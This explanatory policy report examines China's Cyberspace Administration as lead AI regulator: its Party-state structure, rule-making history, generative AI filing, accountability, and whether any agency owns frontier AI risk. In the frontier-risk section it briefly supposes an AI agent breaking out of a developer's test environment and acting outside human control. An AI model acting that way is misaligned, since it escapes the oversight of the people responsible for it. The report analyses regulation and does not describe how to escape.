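# China's Cyberspace Administration as lead AI regulator and the question of who owns frontier AI risk

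## The agencies, their legal status and what it means to own a risk

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's internet and data regulator. It has led the writing of the country's binding rules on artificial intelligence and enforces them. The rules cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. A company must file a chatbot with the CAC before offering it to the Chinese public. The ministries for science, industry and public security share the work, and the state planning commission joined them in 2023.

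China has a clear lead regulator for AI services. It is harder to say whether anyone there is responsible for extreme risks from the most capable models. Senior officials do talk about such risks. On 3 November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which the CAC organises, Premier Li Qiang urged countries to cooperate in preventing loss of control and misuse of technology, according to 聯合新聞網's *李強烏鎮峰會提AI治理提倡議 反對構建「數位鐵幕」* (2026), a report from a Taiwanese news site. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) recounts. Chen presumably thinks that China does not yet have a complete one. Such statements do not make any agency responsible for these risks. To find out which agency, if any, is responsible, it helps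 to know what kind of body each one is and what legal force its rules have.

### One institution with two names

The CAC is both a state agency and a Communist Party office, an arrangement Chinese officials call "one institution with two names". Under its state name (literally "State Internet Information Office"), it issues rules, grants licences and fines companies. Under its Party name, it is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The commission is a body of the Party's Central Committee that brings together the heads of the main Party and state departments, the central bank and the military.

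Its personnel show how the Party and state halves fit together, since an official appointed by the cabinet also does Party work. On 20 September 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, appointed Zhang Yongjun deputy director of the CAC in place of Niu Yibing (Xinhua, *China's State Council appoints, removes officials*, 2026). A notice from 中央网信办 (2026), the Party office's abbreviated name, lists him as deputy director of both the Party office and the state one. On 5 November he chaired a video meeting of the whole cyberspace system. The meeting was purely Party business, launching study sessions for Party members on the latest plenum of the Central Committee.

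Zhuang Rongwen has directed both offices since 2018. He still held both posts on 1 December 2026, when the CAC's website posted *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (庄, 2026), his essay for the Party journal *Qiushi* on governing the "online ecosystem". He is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, as was every previous CAC director.

Cai Qi, the chair of the commission, ranks above Zhuang. Xi Jinping used to chair it, and press reports based on unnamed sources date the handover to early 2023. Matt Sheehan's mid-2026 guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, names Cai as the current chair and describes him as Xi's chief of staff and right-hand man. Cai sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, and ranks fifth in the Party, according to *Xi Jinping’s ‘chief of staff’ Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm* (Ma, 2026).

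The double identity matters because an ordinary ministry cannot give orders to another of the same rank, whereas a Party commission can set the direction for all of them. The CAC is the office that prepares and carries out this commission's work. Sheehan considers this close link to the leadership the CAC's great advantage. The double identity also makes the CAC opaque to outsiders. Unlike most Chinese agencies, it does not regularly publish its structure, budget or duties. Its published rules are therefore the best evidence of its responsibilities, but an internal Party assignment could exist without any public record.

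Party work also shapes what the CAC looks for. Sheehan calls the agency "fundamentally a Party-centric, content/ideology-focused, and largely domestic-facing organization". Zhuang's essay fits that description, though it also shows the remit growing. He writes that his system now governs data, algorithms, large models and agents as well as information, and that it has moved from managing content to managing content, conduct and the parties responsible. That is a claim to govern the most advanced AI, but the essay builds on Xi's warning that the Party cannot stay in power for long unless it masters the internet, and the problems Zhuang lists include rumours, fraud and disorderly uses of AI.

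### The other agencies

The Ministry of Science and Technology (the science ministry, or MOST) ran China's early AI planning, including the national AI development plan of 2017. In 2023 it too took on a Party role, as the office of a new Central Science and Technology Commission. Its staff now describe it to Sheehan as China's equivalent of the White House science office: it advises the leadership on where technology is going and funds large projects, but has little direct part in regulating AI at home.

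The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry, or MIIT) is responsible for telecoms and for AI in industrial settings. It co-signs the CAC's AI rules, and institutes under it do much of the testing, certification and other technical work behind those rules.

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police, enforces cybersecurity and criminal law. It sometimes writes rules with the CAC. For example, the two agencies planned joint regulations on how large platforms protect personal information, according to Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million*.

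The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is China's economic planning agency and has wide power over public funding. It leads the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. After ChatGPT's debut, China's leadership reportedly asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries, but Beijing has never made that assignment public.

Two technical bodies work under the CAC. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, turns the general wording of AI rules into tests that a company can run. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, has branches in the provinces and has been under the CAC since 2018. In 2025 they jointly published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a catalogue of AI risks that includes loss of human control.

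Other ministries have smaller roles. The commerce ministry handles export controls, the foreign ministry leads AI diplomacy, and Chen Yixin's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, takes part in testing AI for cyber vulnerabilities. Sheehan wrote his guide to advise American officials on whom to approach. He recommends the CAC for mandatory testing of frontier models, the science ministry for the long-term course of the technology, and the planning commission for AI policy as a whole. An official who wanted to discuss a model escaping human control could make a case for any of the three. Sheehan warns that turf wars inside the system are hard to see from abroad and that parts of his account are informed speculation. That caution applies most to the planning commission's role and less to the CAC's lead, which is clear from the rules themselves.

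### What the rules are worth

Sheehan notes that almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministries, the CAC and the planning commission rather than the bodies above them. This limits the regulations' legal weight, because Chinese rules are ranked and a lower-ranking rule may not contradict a higher one.

| Rank | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Binding, with the widest choice of penalties | Cybersecurity Law, amended in October 2025 |
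| State Council regulation | The State Council | Binding, within the limits of the laws | Regulations on network data security, in force since 2025 |
| Departmental rule | One or more central agencies | Binding, with small penalties of its own | Interim measures on generative AI services, 2023 |
| Standard | The national standards authorities, often from a TC260 draft | Voluntary, unless the state makes it mandatory or a regulator relies on it | Security requirements for generative AI services |
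| Framework | Agencies or expert committees | Not binding | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 |

When several agencies issue a departmental rule together, the lead agency is listed first, and the order of the other co-signatories roughly indicates their influence. Since mid-2023 the planning commission has been listed second on key AI rules. The table does not include State Council plans such as AI+. These plans set goals for ministries and provinces, and a company cannot violate them as it can a rule.

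The difference between a law and a departmental rule matters for dangerous technology because it limits the penalties an agency can create. Under China's law on administrative penalties, a departmental rule can add only a warning, a public criticism or a fine below a ceiling that the State Council sets. For anything heavier, the agency has to rely on a law. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (roughly 1.4 million US dollars) for a company and 1 million yuan for the individuals directly responsible, and authorities can also suspend a business. The amendment also added the law's first clause on AI, which Mondaq describes as a pair of principles, support for development and regulation for security. These principles provide a basis for later rules, but they do not by themselves assign any agency to watch for a particular danger.

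A document with low legal rank can still affect what companies do. If the CAC checks a company's filing against a TC260 standard, the company will meet that standard even if it is labelled voluntary. The framework puts no such pressure on anyone until a standard or rule adopts its contents.

### Safety, security and frontier risk

These documents are hard to read for evidence about extreme risk because Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" to mean protection against people who mean harm. Chinese regulators also speak of *neirong anquan*, content security, which means keeping politically or legally forbidden material out of what a system produces. An instruction to strengthen "AI *anquan*" could therefore concern censorship, hackers,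 leaked data or a model that resists being switched off, and a reader can only tell which from the detailed provisions. Sheehan uses both English words when translating the name of a new group in TC260, the "AI Safety/Security Working Group".

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is also imprecise. It can mean an AI system acting outside human direction, or a technology whose effects are no longer contained. Li Qiang's speech at Wuzhen allows either reading. According to 聯合新聞網, he said that large models and agents were beginning to give the internet the ability to learn, decide, act and evolve by itself, which points to the first meaning. He also said that people must keep the leading role, but he was arguing that AI should not replace them wholesale, which is a concern about work and dignity as much as about AI escaping human direction.

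In this report, *frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents built on them. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. *Frontier risk* means large-scale harm from frontier AI, through either loss of control or serious misuse. In loss of control, an AI system acts outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse. In serious misuse, people use AI to mount major cyberattacks or to make biological or chemical weapons. The definition excludes a chatbot that repeats a banned slogan or invents a court case, even if the CAC takes it seriously.

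Frontier risk also differs from content risk in its timing. Forbidden content does its damage when the public sees it, so a check before public launch comes in time. A frontier model could do harm months before the company applies to launch anything, for example if an agent breaks out of the developer's test environment or a thief copies the model. Once a developer has put a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) online for anyone to download, no regulator can recall them. A strict check before public release is worth having, but it covers only part of the risk.

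### What a risk owner needs

"Risk owner" is not a term of Chinese law. The test below is this reference's own, and the final sections apply it to the Chinese agencies. A body owns a risk if it has:

1. **A stated mandate.** A law, a rule or a published assignment names both the body and the risk. A general responsibility for "AI *anquan*" does not count unless something beneath it mentions loss of control or the relevant kinds of misuse.
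2. **A right to information.** The body can require developers to hand over test results and report incidents, including for models that they have not released.
3. **Technical capacity to test.** It has the staff, computing power and methods to find out for itself what a model can do, without taking the developer's word for it.
4. **Power to halt development or release.** Stopping a launch is the easier half. Stopping a training run, or the use of a model inside the company that built it, takes a different and broader power.
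5. **A duty to respond to incidents.** When something goes wrong the body *must* act. Plenty of agencies may act if they choose to, and each of them can also choose to wait.

A Chinese regulator could meet this standard, and the CAC would easily meet most of it on political content. Its rules make it responsible for content security, and it enforces them by requiring registration and testing before deployment, with technical standards that specify the tests. It can keep a service off the market, and it polices online content every day.

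Formal duties matter even in a one-party state, where the leadership can hand any crisis to any agency overnight. Political power lies with the Party, and a call from Cai Qi's office would probably stop a training run faster than any departmental rule. But the leadership can only make that call if it knows there is a problem. An overnight order can supply the fourth and fifth items on the list, and even the first, but not a team of testers who have worked with the model before or a warning that no developer was required to send.

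One agency does not have to hold all five. For example, the CAC could collect the reports, an institute under the industry ministry could run the tests, and the police could shut down the servers. Shared ownership works if the agencies have agreed beforehand who tells whom and who decides when they disagree. Otherwise, each can reasonably assume that another is dealing with the risk.

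## How the Cyberspace Administration came to write China's AI rules

When China's leaders first made AI a national priority, they had the science ministry coordinate the work. In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. It was mostly a plan for building an industry, with a loose timetable for regulation. The science ministry set up advisory committees and directed money to research, while provinces and cities competed for AI companies with subsidies and research parks. The CAC had only a marginal role in those years, according to Singer and Sheehan (2025) in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. They attribute the light regulation of the time to a belief in Beijing that China was behind and had to build quickly. Leaders also thought of AI as a set of separate tools, such as face and speech recognition,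 much like other technologies the state had promoted successfully.

The science ministry did take an interest in governance. An expert committee connected to it published eight principles for responsible AI in June 2019 and a set of ethical norms in September 2021. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) lists both among early policy documents. The norms called for humans to keep control of AI and to bear ultimate responsibility for it. They were closer to today's worry about loss of control than the content rules the CAC was drafting at the time, but they were only high-level guidance. In 2021 the ministry also drafted a measure on ethics in science and technology, which the Central Committee and the State Council issued in March 2022.

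Meanwhile the CAC was writing binding rules for companies. The science ministry signed neither the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms nor the 2022 rules on deepfakes, and by then it was clearly the junior agency in regulating AI.

### The CAC's legal powers

The CAC originally dealt with online content. In May 2011 the State Council set up the State Internet Information Office inside its own information office, which was the Party's external propaganda office under a government name. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley traces this history in *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), an article for DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. In February 2014 a new Party leading group on cybersecurity, chaired by Xi Jinping, held its first meeting. A senior propaganda official ran both the group's office and the internet office. The Party upgraded the group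 to the present Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission in 2018.

The State Council gave the agency its first major legal powers on 26 August 2014. Its one-sentence *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014) put the re-established office in charge of managing internet content nationwide, along with supervision and enforcement. Xinhua's *New office to regulate Internet content in China* (2014) linked the decision to false reports and libel on Chinese social media.

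The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 extended the agency's role beyond online content. It made the "state cybersecurity and information departments" responsible for planning and coordinating several regulators' work on cybersecurity, including standards for critical network equipment, security reviews and the transfer of important data abroad. Most readers take the phrase to mean the CAC and its local branches. In 2021 the legislature passed the Data Security Law, which gave the CAC overall coordination of online data security, and the Personal Information Protection Law, which gave it overall planning, coordination and supervision of privacy work.

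The CAC can manage and supervise online content and punish violations, but its legal role in cybersecurity and data is mostly to coordinate work that other agencies also do. Horsley considers it unclear whether the CAC can make rules by itself outside content and cross-border data. AI came within the CAC's reach because algorithms had begun to choose what people saw online and, soon afterwards, to generate it. None of its existing powers had made it the regulator of AI as such.

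### Toutiao and the face swaps

The first of these changes came with Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), a news app from ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. Toutiao's algorithm filled each user's feed based on their interests, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) follows the recommendation algorithm rules back to an interview ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, gave to the business magazine *Caijing* in December 2016. Zhang said the app should not teach its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief.

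The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, responded within the month. Its editorial argued, without naming Toutiao, that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever. In September 2017 the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms three days in a row, over vulgar content, the "information cocoon" around each reader, and copyright. The last article called on the government to improve its regulations.

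Regulators then acted against the company directly. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers. Two days later the app replaced its default feed of social news with a channel promoting the Party's "new era". In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. That month the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes, and Zhang Yiming apologised in public.

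Apps of this kind had real problems, including deceptive medical advertisements and near-pornographic posts, but Sheehan thinks control over the news mattered more. The Party had always been able to hold somebody responsible when a website featured a story it disapproved of. On Toutiao nobody filled that role, because no editor had picked the story and each user saw a different selection.

Deepfakes came to officials' attention in February 2019, when an internet user calling himself "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama with one actress's face replaced by another's. The clip went viral, and he took it down within two days and apologised. At first officials treated face swapping as a matter of people's rights over their own likeness, and by April a legislative subcommittee had proposed a ban in the civil code. In August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most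 downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its launch, and journalists began asking the CAC's deputy director what he would do about it.

The CAC responded in late 2019 with two sets of rules, neither precise enough to settle much. In November, together with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator, it banned the use of deep learning to make fake news and required labels on false audio and video. Sheehan considers the November rules a hurried reaction to Zao. In December the CAC issued broader rules on online content, telling platforms to use their recommendation systems to push "positive" material and keep illegal material out.

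The CAC was also preparing something more thorough. Early in 2019 it had asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The committee, led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, studied recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the automatic detection of forbidden content. It held workshops with companies, drafted technical requirements for news recommendation and collected examples of deepfake software. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee published a five-year outline for building a "rule of law-based society". The outline's many items included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and Sheehan credits the CAC with getting them onto the list.

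The recommendation algorithm rules came into force on 1 March 2022. Platforms must manually intervene in lists of trending topics to fit "mainstream value orientations", and must let users switch off personalised recommendations. The rules also restrict price discrimination and protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The phrase "artificial intelligence" does not appear in them. The deep synthesis rules, which cover AI-made or AI-altered text, images, audio and video, came into force on 10 January 2023. Providers must label such material, check users' requests and the system's output, and remind users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice. Both sets of rules require some providers to file their algorithms with the CAC.

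### How an idea becomes a rule

Sheehan describes Chinese AI policy as passing through a funnel with four layers. The first is an event or a change in technology that creates a problem. The second is the Party's ideology and Xi's own priorities, which determine what sort of problem it is and which answers are acceptable. In the third, which Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over solutions. In the fourth, the bureaucracy writes the rule. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers, and Sheehan does not claim that every rule passes through them in order.

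Xi has a smaller part in making the AI rules than many foreigners assume. State media often describe him as directing policy in other fields, but when Sheehan wrote in 2023, they had not done so for the AI rules. Sheehan could trace many of the provisions to Chinese scholars and think tanks. He sees Xi as setting the general direction and settling decisions that are stuck, as a last resort.

The protection for delivery workers shows how an idea unrelated to the CAC's concerns can get into one of its rules. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food delivery. It drew on years of work by Chinese sociologists and described riders running red lights because an algorithm had cut their delivery times to the minimum. The article caused a public outcry. In July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms, and the CAC's draft rules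 in August included a clause on the subject. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article had prompted the clause. He thinks the CAC is unusually sensitive to public anger because its daily work is monitoring and censoring online discussion.

Companies can influence the wording too. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, saw large commercial potential in AI-made media. In May 2020 its research institute published a report arguing that "deepfake" was an unfair name for the whole technology and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. Chinese state media had never used the term before. The CAC's January 2022 draft used Tencent's term, with a definition broad enough to include AI-written text and image enhancement. Sheehan cannot establish whether Tencent lobbied for this directly. The new name may have softened the rule, but it may also have helped extend it to products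 that nobody would have called deepfakes.

The filing system seems to have both Chinese and foreign origins. In 2016, the legal scholar Liu Deliang called for a registry of algorithms after a student died following treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

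Most of the drafting takes place out of public view. For the algorithm and deep synthesis rules, Sheehan reconstructs the following steps:

1. One of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus takes the lead. It consults outside lawyers, engineers and companies, sometimes more than a hundred people for a single rule, and may ask some of them to write sections.
2. The bureau circulates its text to the other bureaus of the CAC.
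3. The CAC sends the text to other ministries and agencies for comment.
4. The CAC publishes a draft, usually under its own name alone, and invites comments from the public.
5. It revises the draft and consults the ministries again.
6. It issues the final rule, often with other agencies as co-signatories.

Agencies that sign a regulation can add their own concerns to it. The final recommendation algorithm rules ban the use of algorithms for unfair competition, which the draft did not. The State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition authority, joined as a signatory after the draft, and Sheehan considers it the likely source of the ban.

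Outside experts matter because the CAC knows more about controlling content than about how AI works. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that at one meeting, CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail that ByteDance's representatives had to explain their algorithms with metaphors. Sheehan thinks such meetings taught the regulators what to ask next time.

### The generative AI measures of 2023

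OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC and its partners had signed the deep synthesis rules. Those rules nominally covered it because they applied to generated text, but the regulators had written them with deepfakes in mind. A label that warns viewers about a fake video is less useful for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, and the rules did not cover systems that work offline. By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and the payments company Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms, according to the law professor Angela Zhang in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. On 11 April the CAC published draft measures for generative AI.

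Several of the draft's provisions were close to impossible to meet. Providers had to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, but developers train large language models on text from millions of websites, which contradict one another and contain errors, fiction and opinion, so nobody can vouch for all of it. The draft also required that the data infringe no one's intellectual property, and that the model's answers be true and accurate, although every language model sometimes gives false answers. If a model produced forbidden content, the provider had three months to retrain it not to do so again. Retraining could be very expensive, and a company might have had to repeat it as the authorities outlawed new content.

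Chinese scholars held roundtables on the draft and published articles proposing specific changes. Singer and Sheehan call the reaction unprecedented for China's AI policy community. Large companies lobbied more quietly. Baidu had the most immediate interest because it had opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users only a month before the draft appeared.

The critics had good timing, because China's leaders had seen from ChatGPT that their companies were behind, and American export controls from October 2022 threatened the supply of advanced chips. The economy was also weak, with youth unemployment at 21.3 percent in June 2023. Zhang Linghan, one of the scholars most involved in the debate, later summed up the argument in the title of an analysis of the policy: failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. This was an effective argument to make to security officials because it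 treated heavy regulation as a security risk too.

The CAC and six other agencies signed the final Interim Measures on 10 July, and the measures took effect on 15 August. The table lists the main changes, based on comparisons by Angela Zhang and in Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
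| Scope | No explicit exemption for research or internal use | Applies only to services offered to the public in China; research and non-public use fall outside (Article 2) |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate and objective (Article 7) | Providers must take appropriate measures to improve it (Article 7) |
| Accuracy of output | Providers must ensure it (Article 4) | Providers must take appropriate measures towards it (Article 4) |
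| False information | Providers must prevent it | Providers must increase transparency and reduce *harmful* false information |
| Model produces illegal content | Provider must retrain the model within three months (Article 15) | No three-month limit; other ways of filtering content are acceptable |
| User data | Ban on profiling users | No such ban; providers may not unlawfully keep input that identifies a user or share input (Article 11) |
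| Misbehaving users | Provider must suspend or end the service, even for breaches of commercial or social ethics (Article 19) | Provider may instead warn the user or limit some functions, and only illegal acts count (Article 14) |
| Support for industry | No equivalent of the new Article 6 | Sharing of computing power, access to public data, use of secure chips (Article 6) |

The changes on accuracy were a great relief to developers. They now had to make a proper effort rather than guarantee a result, a requirement that a company can meet and document. Angela Zhang compares this to the difference between strict liability and negligence.

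The first row of the table matters most for frontier risk. The measures do not apply to a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally. They therefore do not cover the period before release, when a frontier model can already do harm.

Angela Zhang believes that officials who wanted to promote AI prevailed over those who wanted strict control. She calls the text a compromise after intense negotiation between the CAC and other authorities, and warns that such leniency could leave regulation so far behind the technology that accidents, or even disasters, follow. The CAC gave up much of its claim over research and internal use but kept its control over what reaches the public. Providers must still uphold "core socialist values", and public services that can influence opinion still need a security assessment and an algorithm filing before launch. TC260 then wrote detailed requirements,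 which Singer and Sheehan consider clearer but still highly burdensome.

### What the signatures show

The next table lists the bodies that issued the main documents on algorithms and AI between 2021 and 2023, in the order Sheehan and Angela Zhang give them.

| Document | Date | Issuing bodies, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm rules, draft | 27 August 2021 | CAC |
| Guiding opinions on algorithms (general guidance) | 17 September 2021 | CAC; Party propaganda department; education; science; industry; public security; culture and tourism; market regulation; broadcasting |
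| Recommendation algorithm rules | 31 December 2021 | CAC; industry; public security; market regulation |
| Deep synthesis rules, draft | 28 January 2022 | CAC |
| Deep synthesis rules | 25 November 2022 | CAC; industry; public security |
| Generative AI measures, draft | 11 April 2023 | CAC |
| Generative AI interim measures | 10 July 2023 | CAC; planning commission; education; science; industry; public security; broadcasting |

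The CAC is listed first among the signatories every time, and it published each draft alone, which is strong evidence that it led the work. The planning commission joined the list in 2023, when it took on a coordinating role in AI policy. Singer and Sheehan see the commission's second place as a sign of its rise, and add that signature order affects budgets and careers.

Any two ministries in the table that sign the same document always appear in the same order, so their positions may not reflect their influence. Education comes before science, science before industry, and industry before public security. It is hard to believe that the education ministry had more say over generative AI than the industry ministry, whose institutes do much of the technical work. The order below the CAC looks more like a fixed protocol, and if so, the planning commission would probably come second on any AI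 rule it signed. The fact that it signed in 2023, after signing neither of the earlier rules, is better evidence of its new role than its position on the list.

Signatures are weak evidence of who wrote a particular clause. The labour ministry did not sign the recommendation algorithm rules, although they protect delivery workers. The list of signatories also doesn't show which agency objected to what, or which one will enforce the rules. The science ministry's return as a signatory in 2023 might mean that it had a say over how companies train models, or only that the new measures touched on research and somebody thought the ministry should be included.

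### Why the CAC?

The CAC's political mandate surely helped it take the lead, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The Party regards control of information as essential to its rule, and the CAC works for a Party body that Xi once chaired. But the science ministry also had a mandate, from a State Council plan specifically about AI. And the Central Committee asked for rules on algorithms and deepfakes only in December 2020, when the CAC had already been working on both for well over a year, so to some extent the CAC had obtained its own mandate.

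The CAC's existing powers over content explain more of how it came to write the AI rules. Angela Zhang counts more than 30 Chinese regulations on online content and thinks the AI rules clearly grew out of them. In 2018, for example, the CAC began to require security assessments for internet services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". Under the AI rules, companies must file algorithms that meet the same test. The CAC already had a legal category, a procedure and officials who knew how to use them. When Toutiao began using an algorithm to select news, the CAC could regulate the algorithm as another online service.

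The CAC also moved early. By the time ChatGPT appeared, it had spent nearly four years on the subject, issued four sets of rules and built a filing system it could reuse for the next technology. Singer and Sheehan point out that many provisions of the early rules were too vague to enforce, but the CAC's staff learned from them what information was useful and what companies could actually do.

Competition between agencies is harder to assess, because most of it happens in private. Sheehan describes Chinese ministries as highly competitive and attributes part of the CAC's growth to "technocratic land grabs". Its expansion was not inevitable. An early assessment from MERICS, a German research institute on China, found that the CAC had not yet extended its powers much beyond censorship and propaganda. In AI, though, it had no strong rival at first. The science ministry mainly handled research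 and development, which had little to do with policing news apps.

The political mood also helped the Cyberspace Administration. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens its control over technology when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels behind. Between 2020 and 2022, many in the Party believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. The leadership was also disciplining the country's technology companies on many fronts, which favoured an agency that specialised in control.

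Of these explanations, the CAC's existing powers over content seem to me the most important, followed by its early action. The content powers explain both why the CAC became the regulator and what it regulated. Other bodies often led on AI policy that was not about content. The science ministry drafted the measure on research ethics, and in 2023 the CAC had to give way on research and internal use. If this explanation is right, there is no reason to expect the CAC's lead to extend automatically to dangers unrelated to content. In 2023 Sheehan questioned whether the CAC could keep its position as regulation moved on to self-driving cars, finance and frontier research. In 2025 he and Singer named a leading agency for each earlier period of Chinese AI policy, but listed the leader for the period that began that year as "TBD".

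### Can anyone hold the CAC to account?

The CAC regulates companies as a state agency would, but it belongs to the Party. In March 2018 the State Council published a list of its institutions, with a note that the CAC was directly under the Central Committee. Horsley argues in her DigiChina article that this status lets the CAC use the powers of an administrative agency while escaping many of the duties. Ordinary agencies must publish annual reports on open government information, and people can normally appeal their decisions or sue them. The CAC publishes no such reports, and it is not clear that anyone can take it to court.

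Her main example is the ride-hailing company DiDi. On 2 July 2021, two days after DiDi had raised 4.4 billion US dollars in New York, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the company and stopped it from registering new users. The rules at the time did not make clear that a foreign share sale could trigger such a review. On 10 July the CAC published a draft revision that would require one in future cases. The review of DiDi was supposed to take at most three and a half months, but it took more than a year and ended in a fine of 1.2 billion US dollars. The CAC withheld the full decision on grounds of national security, so other companies could not learn from it what they had to avoid.

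The few court cases do not settle the question. In 2019 a court in Harbin ruled that the city's internet office was not an administrative organ and so could not be sued. A year later a man sued the Shanghai office over a request for information. He lost because the information was not subject to disclosure, and the office does not seem to have disputed that he could sue it. Horsley found no case against the central CAC.

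The legal status of the CAC's rules is in some doubt. Since 2017 the CAC has classed them on its website as departmental rules, which are binding. But the Personal Information Protection Law uses the term "CAC provisions" where Chinese laws normally use "departmental rules". Horsley suggests they might be something else, perhaps a new category of legislation. This is probably a smaller problem for the main AI rules, since ordinary ministries signed them too.

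The best reply to the criticism is that the law should consider what a body does rather than its institutional position. The State Council has told the Party's propaganda department, which also contains several state agencies, that such bodies should in principle count as administrative organs when they perform state functions in their own name. Horsley acknowledges that this view is gaining ground. The CAC also follows many normal procedures. It usually publishes drafts for 30 days of comment, and the State Council formally appoints its leaders.

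Its enforcement procedures have also improved. Cai (2017) noted in *China's Cybersecurity Regulators Issue Procedural Rules to Strengthen Enforcement Power* that the agency had no procedural rules of its own for enforcement until it issued the first set that year. Those rules, the State Internet Information Office's *Regulations for Internet Content Management Administration Law Enforcement Procedures* (2017), applied only to content, but on paper they allowed appeals and lawsuits. Horsley complained in August 2022 that the CAC had neither extended them to its newer fields nor updated them after a reform of the law on administrative penalties. A month later, the CAC published a draft that did both, as a further DigiChina analysis describes.

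The final version of the CAC's administrative law enforcement procedures took effect on 1 June 2023. It has 58 articles and sets out each stage from opening a case to carrying out the penalty, according to WilmerHale's *China’s CAC Promulgates Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures* (2023). A company facing a penalty has the right to be heard and to defend itself, as China Justice Observer's *China Issues Procedural Rules for Cyber Law Enforcement* reports. In 2025 the CAC published its first comprehensive annual report on internet law, a 278-page document. Lingua Sinica's *Laying Down the Law* (2025) argues that "rule by law" would be a more accurate name for the report's subject than "rule of law".

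These reforms answer part of the criticism by giving companies a clearer idea of how the CAC will treat them during an investigation. But the right to be heard by the CAC does not include a right to have a court review its decision. The procedures are also designed for cases where the CAC acts against someone, so they would be of little help if it failed to act on a warning about a dangerous model. Outsiders would have trouble even finding out whether the CAC had been responsible for acting.

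## Filing and testing of AI services before public release

The CAC's strongest power over AI is to decide which services the Chinese public may use. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed its national filing procedure, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A company in Hangzhou that had trained its own language model and wanted to offer a chatbot to everyone in mainland China would have to file twice, once for the algorithm and once for the chatbot as a generative AI service.

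### Two filing systems

Algorithm filing, the older system, began with the recommendation algorithm rules of 2022. According to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), these rules cover algorithms that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or schedule work. In 2023 the deep synthesis rules extended the duty to AI-made media, covering companies that supply the technology as well as those that offer the service. Under Article 24 of the 2022 rules, a company has ten working days after launch to submit a form describing its algorithm, along with its own assessment. Algorithm filing therefore mostly gives the CAC a register of algorithms already in use.

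Generative AI filing takes place before launch and involves tests. Article 17 of the 2023 measures mentions only a security assessment and an algorithm filing, and the CAC developed the separate generative AI filing when it implemented that article. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, Sabio's guide for foreign companies, describes two routes. A company that developed, fine-tuned or deployed a model itself must file with the national CAC. A company whose app calls a model that someone else has already filed only has to register the app with its provincial internet office. The Hangzhou company trained its own model, so it needs the full filing.

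### The legal trigger

Both systems apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". The phrase comes from the 2018 rules on security assessments, which the CAC issued with the public security ministry. Those rules covered forums, microblogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming and any other service that gave the public a channel for expressing opinions or could mobilise people to do particular things.

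The phrase suited the CAC's concern about rumours and protests, but it is an odd fit for a chatbot, which talks to one person at a time. Singer and Sheehan argue in their Carnegie paper that a forbidden remark about Taiwan in a private chat threatens the Party less than a viral post. In practice the CAC reads the phrase broadly. Sabio advises companies to expect filing or registration for almost any generative product open to the mainland public, including translation tools and coding assistants.

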